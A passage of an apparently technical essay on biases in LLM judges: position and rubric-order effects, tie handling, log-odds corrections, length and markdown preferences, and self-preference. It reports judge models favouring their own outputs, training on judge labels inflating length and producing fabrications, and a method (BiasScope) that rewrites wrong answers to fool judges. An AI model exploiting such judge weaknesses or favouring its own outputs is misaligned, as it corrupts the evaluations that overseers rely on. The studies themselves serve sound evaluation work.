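*Judging the Judges* seems to contradict these results. In it, Soumik gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, 50 pairs of identical responses and let them declare a tie. The shares of verdicts for the first and second slots differed by at most 0.04, or two pairs out of 50. Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible in these models, and suggests better instruction tuning as the reason.

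The difficulty is that a tie is the obvious answer when two responses are identical, and ties add nothing to the score. If a judge declares a tie on a share t of the pairs, its expected score is:

(1 − t) × (2σ(κ) − 1)

With κ at 1 and no ties, the judge would score 0.46. If it declared ties on 92% of pairs, it would score only 0.04. So a score of 0.04 can come from a judge whose position term would move B's probability of winning an evenly matched pair from 27% to 73%.

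The low scores suggest that the judges declared many ties. If they had picked a slot at random for every pair, the difference between the two shares would typically have been about 0.14, and five judges would rarely all stay within 0.04.

LLMAdBench shows how much ties can hide position bias. One of its questions is which version better preserves the usefulness of the answer apart from the advertisement, and that part is the same in both versions. With unlabelled advertisements, Gemini 3.1 Pro declared a tie in 91% of these comparisons and was inconsistent on only 12%. When asked which version it preferred overall for the same pairs, it declared a tie in 2% and was inconsistent on 33%.

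Soumik's score also subtracts one slot's share from the other's, so a preference for the first slot on some pairs would cancel a preference for the second on others, as it does in the first-slot share. Better instruction tuning is also an unconvincing explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are newer than the Gemini and Claude models Soumik tested, and both clearly favour the second slot in LLMAdBench.

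His result still shows that when judges may declare ties and two responses are plainly equal, these five models don't consistently prefer either slot. This may not hold for real pairs, which almost always differ in some way, because a judge that detects a small difference may pick a winner instead of declaring a tie.

A stricter version of the test would remove the tie option and read the label from token probabilities, as AlpacaEval 2.0 does. With identical responses, d is zero, so the log-odds of the first response's name would estimate κ directly. The estimate would also include any preference for the name, since a judge might output "A" more often regardless of position. The developer could check for this by swapping the names.

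### Order effects in the rubric

Judges that grade one response at a time can also have a position bias. Their prompt often lists the possible scores with a description of each, so choosing a score resembles answering a multiple-choice question. Xu and colleagues tested whether a score's place in the list affects how often a judge chooses it. They used six open-weight models (models anyone can download) to grade stories, news summaries and chatbot replies.

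For a five-point scale, they gave each item to the judge ten times with the scores in a different order, so that every score appeared twice at each place in the list. An unbiased judge would then choose each place 20% of the time, even if most responses deserved a 4. These were the results for three of the models on the news summaries:

| Judge | Chose the first place | Chose the last place |
|---|---|---|
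| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The direction of the bias depends on the model, as it does with pairs of responses. Larger models aren't consistently more or less biased. The larger GPT-OSS model is nearly unbiased, but Gemma 3 27B is more biased than the 12B version. Xu and colleagues found the bias on scales with two, three, five and nine points, and it was usually weakest with three or five.

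A shift of a few percentage points in how often a judge chooses each position can change which response ranks first. When Xu and colleagues ranked the responses to each prompt by score, changing only the order of the rubric produced a different winner on 15% to 41% of prompts. Each prompt had just four responses, some presumably of similar quality, so many of the changes may be between near-equals. They would still matter to a developer who uses the judge to pick the best of several responses, or to label one of them as preferred for training.

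Some prompts ask for several ratings at once, such as coherence, fluency and relevance. Xu and colleagues found that the order of these criteria also changes the scores, even when the prompt doesn't describe each score.

If a pairwise judging prompt contains a rubric, the order of the criteria could also affect the labels. An ordinary swap test does not detect this because it changes only the order of the responses. To detect it, a developer has to vary the order of the criteria separately and compare the change in labels with the variation across repeated runs of the original prompt.

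## What randomising the order removes and what it leaves

If a judge prefers the first slot and the program always puts the new model's response there, the new model's win rate will be too high. For example, if the new model and the reference model are equally good, and coming first adds κ = 1 to a response's log-odds of winning, the new model will win 73% of comparisons instead of 50%. Labelling more pairs makes this wrong estimate look more certain, because the confidence interval narrows around 73%.

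Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had four judges compare each of 12 systems against GPT-4o-mini on 24 items, in both orders. Systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their responses came first. The shift varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, although with so few items some of that spread is probably chance.

Anand compares the 8.6 points with 53 published win-rate improvements, whose median was 7.0 points. The comparison is fair for a study that puts one system first and its rival second. If a study instead puts every system first against the same reference, each win rate is only about 4.3 points above its average over the two orders, and most of that cancels when two systems are compared, leaving only the part that varies between systems.

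Researchers still use fixed orders. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much a judge's verdicts vary between runs, always put the reference answer first, and warns that a position preference could have shifted its win rates. In Anand's audit of papers that compare systems with a judge, only 15.9% controlled the order. (His preprint gives the number of papers behind this figure as 92 in one place and 227 in another.)

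### Random order in AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval uses AlpacaFarm's code for randomising the order. If the program already has a label for an instruction and pair of responses, it returns that label. Otherwise it shuffles the responses and converts the judge's answer back into a preference for one of the two models. If the responses are identical, each model gets half a win.

Because the program stores its labels, each pair normally gets one random order, and running the evaluation again returns the same result. This makes a leaderboard reproducible, but rerunning cannot average out an unlucky set of orders. On 805 instructions, the share of pairs in which a model's output is shown first typically differs from half by about 1.8 percentage points. With κ at 1, this would move the win rate of an evenly matched model by about 0.8 points, which is small compared with the other sampling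 error.

According to AlpacaEval's documentation, its annotators should prefer "the first of the pair" half the time because the program randomises the order. This must refer to the order in the dataset, not the order in the prompt. A judge that always chose the first answer in the prompt would also produce a figure of one half, so the figure confirms that the shuffling works but doesn't show whether the judge is biased.

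### How random order shrinks a real lead

Let d be the new model's lead on a pair, in log-odds. Its response wins with probability σ(d + κ) when it comes first and σ(d − κ) when it comes second. Each order is equally likely, so the expected label is:

½[σ(d + κ) + σ(d − κ)]

If the responses are equally good, d is zero, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and the expected label is exactly 0.5, however large κ is. Random order therefore stops either model from gaining an advantage through its slot.

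It does not restore the label that an unbiased judge would give when one response is better. With d = 1 and κ = 2, the better response wins 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. The expected label is 0.61, compared with 0.73 for an unbiased judge. These are expected labels for other values:

| Lead (d) | Unbiased (κ = 0) | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
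| 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The calculations here are worked examples under the additive model, which assumes that position shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both directions. Real judges may not follow this model exactly.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), whose paper *DIAL* presents a method for combining judges' labels with human ones, prove that under this model the expected label is above one half whenever d is positive. Random order therefore never makes the worse response the expected winner. But it shrinks small leads by a larger proportion than big ones, and this can change which model has the higher win rate.

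Suppose model X leads the reference by 1 on every instruction, while model Y leads by 4 on half of them and trails by 2 on the other half:

| Model | Unbiased judge | Random order, κ = 2 | Random order, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Y | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

When κ is 3, the judge ranks Y above X, and adding more instructions would not correct the ranking. X's leads are too small to overcome the disadvantage of the bad slot, whereas Y still wins 73% of the time from that slot on the instructions where it is much better. A position term of 3 is large, and most of the estimates reported above were well below it.

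In training data, the shrinkage resembles label flipping. When κ is 2, it changes the expected label as much as flipping 26% of an unbiased judge's labels would on pairs where d is 1, but only about 4% where d is 4. Position bias under random order therefore adds noise mostly to close pairs, where people also disagree most. This noise still makes the labels less informative, and a developer who also flips labels on purpose would add more of it.

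### Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities

If the judge's probabilities are available for both orders, averaging them as log-odds removes the position term completely:

½[(d + κ) + (d − κ)] = d

With d = 1 and κ = 2, the log-odds are 3 and −1. Their average is 1, which converts to the correct probability of 0.73, whereas averaging the probabilities gives 0.61. Averaging the log-odds still works if κ differs from pair to pair, as long as the first slot helps a response as much as the second slot hurts it.

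The developer has to convert each pair's log-odds back into a probability before averaging over instructions. Models X and Y both have an average lead of 1, so averaging log-odds would make them look equal, although an unbiased judge would give them win rates of 0.73 and 0.55.

A single label of A or B has no finite log-odds, so averaging log-odds requires token probabilities or many runs in each order. It is also sensitive to overconfidence. If a judge gives a probability of 0.9999 in one order when it should give 0.99, the averaged log-odds rise by 2.3, while the averaged probability rises by only half a percentage point. Judges that reason before answering often produce such extreme probabilities.

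*The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses the same idea for verdicts on a five-step scale, from +2 for "A much better" to −2 for "B much better". Suppose the verdict is +2 when a candidate is in slot A and 0 when it is in slot B. Half the difference between the two verdicts is the preference for the candidate (1), and half their sum is the slot bias (also 1).

The ends of the scale can distort the result. Suppose the true preference is 2 and the slot bias is 1. With the preferred response in slot A, the verdict should be 3, but the scale stops at 2. With that response in slot B, the verdict is −1. The calculation then gives a preference of 1.5 and a slot bias of 0.5, both too low.

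In the paper, a DeepSeek judge declared a tie in 95.8% of comparisons between two copies of the same response. On real pairs, it favoured the second slot by 0.33 points on the five-step scale, so a test with identical responses would have missed most of its bias.

### When the two orders disagree

Most developers have labels rather than probabilities, so they need a rule for combining the labels from the two orders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends accepting a verdict if both orders agree and recording a tie if they don't. When the judge must choose a winner and a tie counts as half a win, this gives the same win rate as averaging the two labels, because a disagreement is one win and one loss, which average to half a win.

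For d = 1 and κ = 2, the available procedures give these win rates, assuming that every call is independent:

| Procedure | Calls per pair | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| New model always first | 1 | 0.95 |
| One random order | 1 | 0.61 |
| Both orders, labels averaged | 2 | 0.61 |
| Both orders, disagreement counts as a tie | 2 | 0.61 |
| Both orders, disagreements left out | 2 | 0.88 |
| Both orders, log-odds averaged | 2 | 0.73 |
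| One random order, κ estimated and removed | 1 | 0.73 |

Leaving out pairs where the two orders give different verdicts overstates the better model's lead. In this example, the better model wins both orders on 25.6% of pairs and loses both on 3.5%, so it wins 88% of the pairs that remain. In general, its win rate on the remaining pairs is σ(2d). The position term cancels, but the lead doubles because a response has to win in both orders to count.

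Keeping a winner only if both orders agree, as MT-Bench does, also discards a lot of data, here 71% of the pairs. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges that compare edited images, makes this point about MT-Bench. For one judge, qwen3.5, swapping the order reversed 60.9% of verdicts, while repeating the same prompt reversed only 10.5%. The rule filters out pairs on which the judge is unstable, but it doesn't show which response in those pairs is better.

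The rules differ more when the judge itself can declare a tie. If a response wins in one order and ties in the other, averaging gives it 0.75 of a win. The MT-Bench rule records no winner, while a lenient version described in the image-editing study gives it a full win. A developer can therefore change a leaderboard by switching rules, even if the judge's verdicts stay the same.

*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, reports the order-sensitive pairs separately because an average would hide where the judge picked no consistent winner. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model to only the pairs with a stable winner. If the additive model holds and the gap between two systems is the same on every item, leaving out the order-sensitive pairs would double every gap in score but preserve the ranking.

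The same paper warns against counting the two orders as independent observations. If a judge gives the same verdict in both orders on all 400 pairs, the 800 verdicts amount to only 400 pieces of evidence. At a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, and treating the verdicts as independent would understate it as 1.8.

Counting ties as half-wins causes the same kind of shrinkage in studies of people. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) simulated observers who reported no preference whenever the difference was below a threshold. Splitting those votes equally made the estimated differences too small, because the observers had reported no preference where there was a real difference.

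Voting over more calls doesn't necessarily help. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) examined votes with equal numbers of calls in each order, on items with known correct answers. Lowering the temperature made one judge, Qwen3.6-27B, more repeatable but produced more tied votes.

The additive model shows how this can happen. With d = 1, κ = 2 and two calls in each order, the vote picks the better response 43% of the time, ties 52% of the time and picks the worse response 5% of the time. At a temperature near zero, the judge always chooses the first slot, so every vote ties two against two even though the judge's preference for the better response hasn't changed.

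The results then depend heavily on how ties are scored. In the experiment, switching between counting a tie as no answer and settling it by coin toss changed the estimated effect of lower temperature on Qwen's accuracy by 9.84 percentage points.

### A second order or more pairs

Two calls in opposite orders give a more precise average than two calls with independent random orders, because the favoured slot can't go to the same response twice. With d = 1 and κ = 2, the variance of the averaged label is 0.060 for opposite orders and 0.119 for independent ones. (This is the usual statistical variance, not the disagreement rate that AlpacaEval calls variance.) The calculations are:

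- opposite orders: (0.953 × 0.047 + 0.269 × 0.731) / 4 = 0.060
- independent orders: (0.611 × 0.389) / 2 = 0.119

A developer could instead use the second call to label a new pair. With 800 calls, they could label 800 pairs once or 400 pairs in both orders. If d is 1 and κ is 2 on every pair, the standard error of the win rate is 1.7 points for 800 single labels and 1.2 for 400 pairs in both orders. If d is instead 4 on half the pairs and −2 on the rest, as for model Y, the errors are 1.7 and 2.0 points. The win rate then depends heavily on which pairs are in the sample, and labelling each pair in both orders doesn't reduce that dependence.

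Let m be a pair's average win probability over the two orders, and h half the difference between the two probabilities. Judging both orders is better when the variance of m across pairs is smaller than the average of h². In the first example, the variance of m is 0 and the average of h² is 0.117. In the second, they are 0.116 and 0.031.

When a judge always repeats its answer and the win rate is near 50%, judging a pair again in the other order improves precision more than judging a new pair only if the verdict changes with the order on more than half of all pairs. Most of the recent judges discussed above were below that level, so labelling new pairs would usually give a more precise win rate.

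A developer can get part of the benefit without extra labels by putting the new model first on exactly half of the pairs, chosen at random, instead of tossing a coin for each pair. In the example where all pairs are alike, this lowers the error of 800 single labels from 1.7 to 1.2 points, the same as judging 400 pairs in both orders.

There are still good reasons to judge each pair in both orders. A fixed benchmark has no new pairs to label, and on any benchmark a new pair requires a new response as well as a new verdict. Judging both orders also shows which labels depend on position, which helps someone who needs to trust individual labels, for example to select training data.

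*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared 20 models with two calls in each order, then again with one call in a random order. The second procedure produced an intransitive cycle among the models' win rates that the first had not. However, the number of calls per pair also fell from four to one, so the random order may not be the cause.

Whether extra calls should vary the order or repeat the same prompt depends on the judge. Feng, Meng and colleagues estimated how much each source contributed to disagreement between verdicts. Order contributed most for Gemma 3 27B and Claude Haiku 4.5, while ordinary variation between calls accounted for 76.3% of the disagreement for a Qwen model and 88.5% for GPT-OSS. They also used preliminary calls to choose between a single verdict and a vote. On 120 new items, the chosen strategy beat the other by 5.9 points on average across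 five settings planned in advance, so a small pilot may be worth running.

### Estimating the position term

A developer can also estimate κ from many pairs and remove it. DIAL does this with a 1977 extension of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a score and every judge its own position term. The lead d is the difference between two models' scores. DIAL fits the scores and position terms together, then uses only the scores to produce the judge's ranking.

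Estimating κ doesn't require both orders for any pair. Suppose A is shown before B, B before C, and A before C, and the log-odds in favour of the first response are 3, 3 and 4. The first two add up to A's lead over C plus 2κ, which is 6. The third is the same lead plus κ, which is 4. So κ is 2, and A leads C by 2. Cai and colleagues prove that κ can be estimated whenever the position effects around some closed loop of comparisons don't cancel, and they never cancel around a loop of three. But if a new model is compared only with the reference and always comes first, the labels determine only the sum of its lead and κ.

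Cai and colleagues also prove that averaged probabilities don't generally fit a Bradley–Terry model. With scores of 0, 1 and 2 and κ at 2, the averaged labels have log-odds of 0.45 between adjacent scores and 1.05 between the lowest and highest. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the larger gap would be the sum of the two smaller ones, or 0.90. The mismatch is often small in practice. When κ is small or the models' scores are close, averaging mostly shrinks all the gaps by a similar factor.

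To test DIAL, researchers collected more than 410,000 judgements from 21 judges on three datasets with human preferences, including Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench. They took five judges that were sensitive to order, limited the swapped order to 5% of comparisons, and added eight artificial judges that responded only to position. A model that did not account for order became much worse at predicting held-out human preferences, while DIAL's performance stayed stable.

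This is good evidence that a position term can make badly unbalanced data usable. A developer who randomises the order never has data that unbalanced, so the benefit in ordinary use is probably smaller.

DIAL also makes stricter assumptions than judging both orders does. Its single κ per judge can correct an overall bias towards one slot, but not the bias of a judge such as Llama 4 Maverick, which seems to favour the first slot on some pairs and the second on others. DIAL also gives each model one score, so it assumes that a model's lead over another is the same on every instruction. That assumption would not hold for Model Y, which wins by large margins but loses often.

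Removing κ recovers the judge's own preferences, which may differ from people's. DIAL's second stage therefore uses a small number of human comparisons to estimate how strongly human preferences follow the ranking direction that the judges share. With 20 models, this means estimating one number instead of the 19 independent scores needed to fit human preferences from scratch. If people's preferences follow the judges' consensus, the expected error in theory falls from 19/(2n) to 1/(2n), where n is the number of human comparisons.

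If people's preferences don't follow the consensus, relying on the consensus introduces an error that more human labels can't remove. To address this, DIAL's adaptive version gives the human labels more weight when that improves its estimated accuracy on held-out human labels.

On Chatbot Arena, fitting to human labels alone reliably gave a solution only with 800 or more comparisons, while DIAL ranked the models well with fewer. A simpler method adjusts the judges' position-corrected scores to be consistent with the human ranking. With more than 800 comparisons, its rank correlation with held-out preferences was within 0.013 of DIAL's, and with 3,200 it was slightly higher. DIAL's more elaborate calibration therefore seems most useful when human labels are scarce.

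### What stays when the responses trade places

A judge without position bias can still be wrong. In their study of rubrics, Xu and colleagues compared rotating the list of scores with keeping it in a fixed order. Rotation detectably improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons, mainly for the most biased judges, and the other four were inconclusive.

Errors also remain in comparisons where the correct answer is known. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a method for picking the best of several solutions to a problem, which collects every verdict in both orders and discards those that depend on the order. When a correct solution was compared with an incorrect one, the majority of its judges still failed to prefer the correct one in about 8% to 22% of cases, depending on the dataset and the model that wrote the solutions.

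Judges also differ in which systems they favour, and these preferences remain after balancing the order. Anand estimates that with one judge and balanced orders, two systems must differ by 10.1 percentage points on 500 items, or 9.8 points on 805 items, for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. The extra 305 items barely lower the threshold because they don't average out a single judge's preferences. Adding a second judge lowers the threshold on 805 items to 7.1 points. The exact values are uncertain because they come from only 11 systems and four judges.

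Randomising the order removes the average effect of position because a response's slot can change while the response stays the same. It also removes the average effect of anything else tied to the slot, such as a judge's bias toward the letter A. It doesn't remove the effect of a feature of the response itself, such as length, because the feature moves with the response. In the France pair, B is the longer response whichever comes first. If the extra length adds c to B's log-odds, the log-odds are d + c + κ when B comes first and d + c − κ when it comes second. Their average is d + c, which still includes the effect of length.

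Collecting more comparisons of the same responses doesn't separate c from d. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for a statistical model that includes both kinds of bias. They show that we can estimate κ from the labels, because the order varies within a pair, but not the effect of a feature fixed to each response. If c is 1 and one model's responses are always longer, that model will win 73% of comparisons against an equally good model, even if the judge has no position bias.

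## Finding features that sway a judge without being quality

A judge that usually picks the longer response may be biased towards length, or it may be picking the more complete answer, which happens to be longer. Only the first is a fault, so a developer should find out which is happening before correcting anything.

A correlate is a measurable feature of a response, such as length or use of markdown, that goes together with winning. It is spurious if it sways the judge without making the response better by the developer's standard. Suppose we add a sentence about the Seine to response A in the France pair. A still answers the question instead of rewording it, so it is no better. If the judge starts choosing A more often, the extra length or detail is swaying it. If the instruction had been to describe Paris, the same sentence would have improved the response, and the judge would have been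 right to reward it.

### Shared taste or shared fault

In AlpacaFarm, people preferred the longer response 62% of the time and simulated annotators 64%. For responses with lists, the figures were 69% and 63%. In one part of the paper, Stanford CRFM treats this similarity as a sign that the simulator has captured human tastes, so models trained in it should behave like models trained on human labels. But the limitations section lists the preference for longer outputs among the crowdworkers' apparent biases, which would mean that the simulator has copied a fault.

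The choice between them depends on the judge's purpose. If the judge is meant to imitate these crowdworkers, its only error is where it differs from them, which is in favouring length 2 points more than they do and lists 6 points less.

The similar rates are also weaker evidence of imitation than they look, because the team tuned the prompts partly to capture stylistic preferences. Two annotators with rates of 62% and 64% could also agree on anywhere from 26% to 98% of pairs. The simulated annotators agreed with people on 65%. If their disagreements were random, they would have chosen the longer response on only about 54% of pairs (0.62 × 0.65 + 0.38 × 0.35). To reach 64%, they must have chosen it on roughly half of the pairs where people preferred the shorter one. A single human annotator, who matches the majority 66% of the time, shows nearly the same pattern. So people and models both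 seem to lean towards length, or something correlated with it, when they disagree with the majority.

Length may even have affected the human ranking of models. People preferred AlpacaFarm's best model, a small one trained with PPO on human labels, to Davinci003 in 55% of comparisons, and preferred ChatGPT to Davinci003 in 53%. Stanford CRFM calls this surprising and suspects the cause was the team's request that ChatGPT keep its responses short. Those responses averaged 333 characters, about half the length of the PPO model's. Without that request, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons in AlpacaEval, compared with 44% for the PPO model, although a slightly different simulated annotator made those choices.

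Length alone doesn't make people prefer a response, however. The untuned LLaMA 7B model wrote the longest responses in the study, averaging 950 characters, and people preferred them to Davinci003's only 6.5% of the time.

### What training does to a correlate

A feature can be a fair guide to quality in ordinary responses and stop being one when developers train a model on the judge's labels. Training raises whatever the reward model scores highly, and adding words is often easier than adding correct information. These are the average lengths in AlpacaFarm, in characters:

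| Model | Trained on human labels | Trained on simulated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 278 | 278 |
| Best-of-4 | 479 | 483 |
| Best-of-16 | 565 | 570 |
| Best-of-128 | 680 | 705 |
| PPO, 80 steps | 624 | 863 |

The paper's text gives the length after PPO as 637 tokens, which would be several times longer than any of these. Its detailed results list the length as 637.7 characters for a model trained for 20 steps on simulated labels, so "tokens" must be a mistake.

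Best-of-n sampling lengthened responses by nearly the same amount with both kinds of label, which fits the similar preference rates. The larger gap for PPO may instead be due to the penalty for moving away from the original model, which the team made ten times weaker when training on simulated labels.

Selection can also reverse the relationship between length and quality. Suppose their correlation is 0.3 among ordinary responses, and a reward model scores each response by its quality plus half its length, both in standard deviations. If quality and length are normally distributed and the program keeps the highest-scoring of 16 responses to each prompt, their correlation among the kept responses is about −0.2. This happens because a short response needs higher quality than a long one to get the same score. A developer who validated the judge on ordinary responses would still believe that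 longer ones tend to be better.

One of AlpacaFarm's test questions was "Who made Berlin?" Before preference training, the model replied in one sentence that the German people did. After PPO on simulated labels, it wrote a long history in which the Romans conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium", which never happened. Stanford CRFM notes that such fabrications continued after training.

### Counting preferences by feature

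The easiest way to look for a spurious correlate is to count how often the judge prefers the response that has more of some feature. AlpacaEval's documentation advises against judges that prefer the longer response 70% of the time or more. This threshold excludes a rule that always picks the longer response, whereas measuring only agreement with people would not clearly exclude it.

Counting how often a judge prefers the longer response needs no new labels, but the result depends on the pairs as much as on the judge. If the longer response is really better on 75% of pairs, a perfect judge fails AlpacaEval's test. If it is better on half, a judge that prefers the longer response 65% of the time passes despite a clear bias. Comparing the judge's rate with people's rate on the same pairs avoids this problem, but it cannot reveal a bias that the judge and people share.

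Features are also correlated with each other. Responses with lists tend to be longer, so some of the preference for lists may be a preference for length, or the reverse. To separate the two, a developer would have to compare responses of similar length with and without a list.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

A more direct test is to edit a response so that only the feature changes. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write such pairs for 50 questions. One set presents the same content in markdown and in plain prose, and Soumik gave the judges each of these pairs in both orders. Another set matches a short answer, averaging 64 words, with a version expanded to about 178 words without new facts.

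Soumik's bias score, used above for position, is here the share of verdicts for the response with the feature minus the share for the other one. These were the scores with a minimal judging prompt:

| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
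| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

If a judge never declares a tie, a score of 0.76 means that it chooses the response with markdown 88% of the time when two responses are otherwise equal. Markdown therefore adds about 2 to the log-odds of being chosen, which would cancel an equal lead for the other response. If the judge declares some ties, the effect on its other verdicts is larger.

The preference for markdown was strongest on mathematics, factual questions and coding, and weakest on creative writing, where Claude scored zero and GPT-4o preferred prose. Soumik points out that headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to read. Each topic has only ten questions, but the pattern suggests that markdown could be a spurious correlate of quality for stories and a partly legitimate one for code.

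Soumik's check with human annotators, described earlier, addresses that possibility, because four of the five judges chose markdown more often than the two annotators did. The annotators chose it 57% of the time on average (63% and 50%), and they agreed on only 53% of the 30 pairs, so the choice was close to arbitrary for them. One annotator was Soumik himself, who knew what the study was about.

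The rates are also hard to compare because the judges could declare ties and the people recorded none. Llama chose markdown on 22 pairs and prose on one, and apparently tied on the other seven. With those ties in the total, its markdown rate is 73%, only moderately above people's 57%, although it almost never preferred prose. GPT-4o chose markdown on 16 pairs and prose on 12, which is 57% without ties, the same as people. The sample is small, but it is strong evidence that Llama and both Gemini models favour markdown more than these two readers did.

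The evidence on length is less clear. The paper's main claims include a preference for shorter responses in all five judges, but its detailed results, shown in the table, give positive scores for three of them. With 50 pairs, the 95% interval around a score near zero can extend up to 0.28 in either direction, so Claude's −0.12 and GPT-4o's −0.04 are compatible with no preference. The difference between Claude and Llama is too large to dismiss as sampling error, so the judges do seem to differ, though none clearly prefers short answers.

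In 16 of the 50 pairs, the rewrite meant to expand the original was shorter. Soumik scored each verdict by actual length, so in those pairs a preference for the longer response was a preference for the original.

A second set of 25 pairs tests whether the judges can recognise when a longer answer is better. Each pair contains a complete answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. The complete answers average 485 words. The judges chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of pairs. (For Claude, the text gives 96% in one place, but the detailed results show 100% with the minimal prompt and 96% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.) A judge that only counted words would also score 100%, so this test is informative only alongside the expansion pairs. Claude and GPT-4o preferred the complete answers but showed no preference for padded ones, as a judge of quality should.

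Edited pairs provide the best evidence that a feature changes the label, but only if the edit changes nothing else. A model that turns prose into markdown may also drop a qualification or make the argument clearer. The test also covers only features that somebody has thought of.

### Pairs where the attractive response is worse

Another approach starts with pairs that have a clear right answer and makes the wrong response superficially appealing, as in the adversarial part of LLMBar, an instruction-following benchmark of 419 pairs. When Liu and colleagues compared prompts, GPT-4o with AlpacaEval's prompt scored 24 points lower on the adversarial pairs than on the natural ones. With the short prompt, the gap was 13 points.

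Tests of this kind show how much superficial features reduce a judge's accuracy, but not which feature is responsible. They need no new human labels once the benchmark exists. Soumik ran his five judges on 200 LLMBar pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the strongest preference for markdown, was also the most accurate at 83.5%. GPT-4o had almost no preference for markdown but scored only 73.4%. A low score may reflect a different bias or a failure to understand the instruction.

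A benchmark can also reward the opposite bias. If the attractive but worse response were always longer, a judge that always chose the shorter response would score 100%. A test for length bias therefore also needs pairs in which the longer response is better, like Soumik's shortened answers.

### Comparing a judge's scores with people's

Some features can't be edited in or out of a response. The best-known example is whether the judge wrote the response itself, since no edit can change that while leaving the text alone. A judge's tendency to favour its own outputs is called self-preference. CoBBLEr, a benchmark of cognitive biases that Koo and colleagues published in 2023, measures it by counting how often a judge rates its own outputs above those of other models. A high count may not show bias, though, because a strong model's outputs may deserve to come first.

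Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human scores to account for quality. They collected responses from nine models to 596 prompts. Three trained annotators rated each response on six qualities, such as helpfulness and completeness, and the same nine models acted as judges. Leaving out the adjustments for each judge and quality, the regression is:

judge's score = α + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family

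"Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the response and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a related model wrote it. When α is 0, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, a response that people score at 0.5 gets 0.40 from the judge if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it. γ therefore measures self-preference among responses that people consider equally good.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own outputs higher than people's ratings would predict, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The effects were small, but so were the differences between the models. A shift of about 0.02, similar to the measured self-preference, could close the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

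Noise in the human scores can produce the same pattern without any self-preference. Suppose a judge scores true quality perfectly and its own responses are 0.10 better than the others. If half of the variation in human scores among responses from the same source is noise, the estimated β will be only 0.5, so the regression will account for 0.05 of the real advantage and count the other 0.05 as self-preference. This bias would be positive for strong models and negative for weak ones, which is roughly what the study found. Annotators agreed poorly on several qualities, with an average alpha of 0.28, so the effect may be considerable.

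Higher quality probably doesn't fully explain why judges favour models from their own family. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis using average scores from judges outside the family instead of human scores, they got similar results. The Claude judges also favoured older and weaker Claude models, which higher quality would not explain. The judgements date from November 2024, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to current models.

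In the same study, the judges gave longer responses higher scores, but this association practically disappeared once the regression included the human scores. On these data, then, the judges had no detectable preference for length beyond what they shared with people. Soumik's result for Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't necessarily contradict this, because he tested later models on pairs in which most of the extra length was filler. In ordinary responses, extra length often comes with extra content, which people also reward.

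A regression on human scores treats the human score as the standard, so it cannot detect a fault that people and judges share. It also assumes that the judge has no other biases that people lack. Suppose a judge scores long answers higher than people do but writes short ones itself. This would lower the scores of its own outputs and could hide a real self-preference. Adding length to the regression, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues did, handles this case, but the developer has to know which features to add.

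### Searching for features nobody has listed

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automate the search for candidate biases. Their program, BiasScope, starts with seven known biases and a set of response pairs with known right answers. A teacher model rewrites each wrong response to appeal to one of the biases while trying to keep the answer wrong. The judge then compares the pairs and explains its choices. When it picks a wrong response, the program prompts it to elaborate on its reasoning, and the teacher reads the elaboration and names the bias that might be responsible.

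The program merges similar candidate biases and tests each one on JudgeBench, a separate set of 620 pairs with objectively correct answers. For each test, the teacher rewrites all the wrong responses to appeal to that bias. If the judge's error rate rises, the program adds the bias to the list, and the search repeats for up to four rounds.

BiasScope found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models. Appealing to these biases raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average. They include novelty bias, where the judge overvalues unusual information, and a preference for answers that match the source text exactly even when other answers are just as good.

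With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the program found 29, 19 or 9 biases depending on which model acted as teacher, so the number of biases is not a reliable property of the judge. Many of the bias names also overlap in meaning. In a run with Qwen2.5 7B, the program listed length, completeness, complexity and richness as separate biases, though all four could describe a preference for longer and more detailed answers.

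To check whether length explained the results, Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten responses back to about their original length. They used RewardBench, a different collection of pairs, because cutting would damage the JudgeBench answers too much:

| Judge's error rate | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 24.9% | 34.7% |
| Rewritten to appeal to biases | 46.4% | 54.7% |
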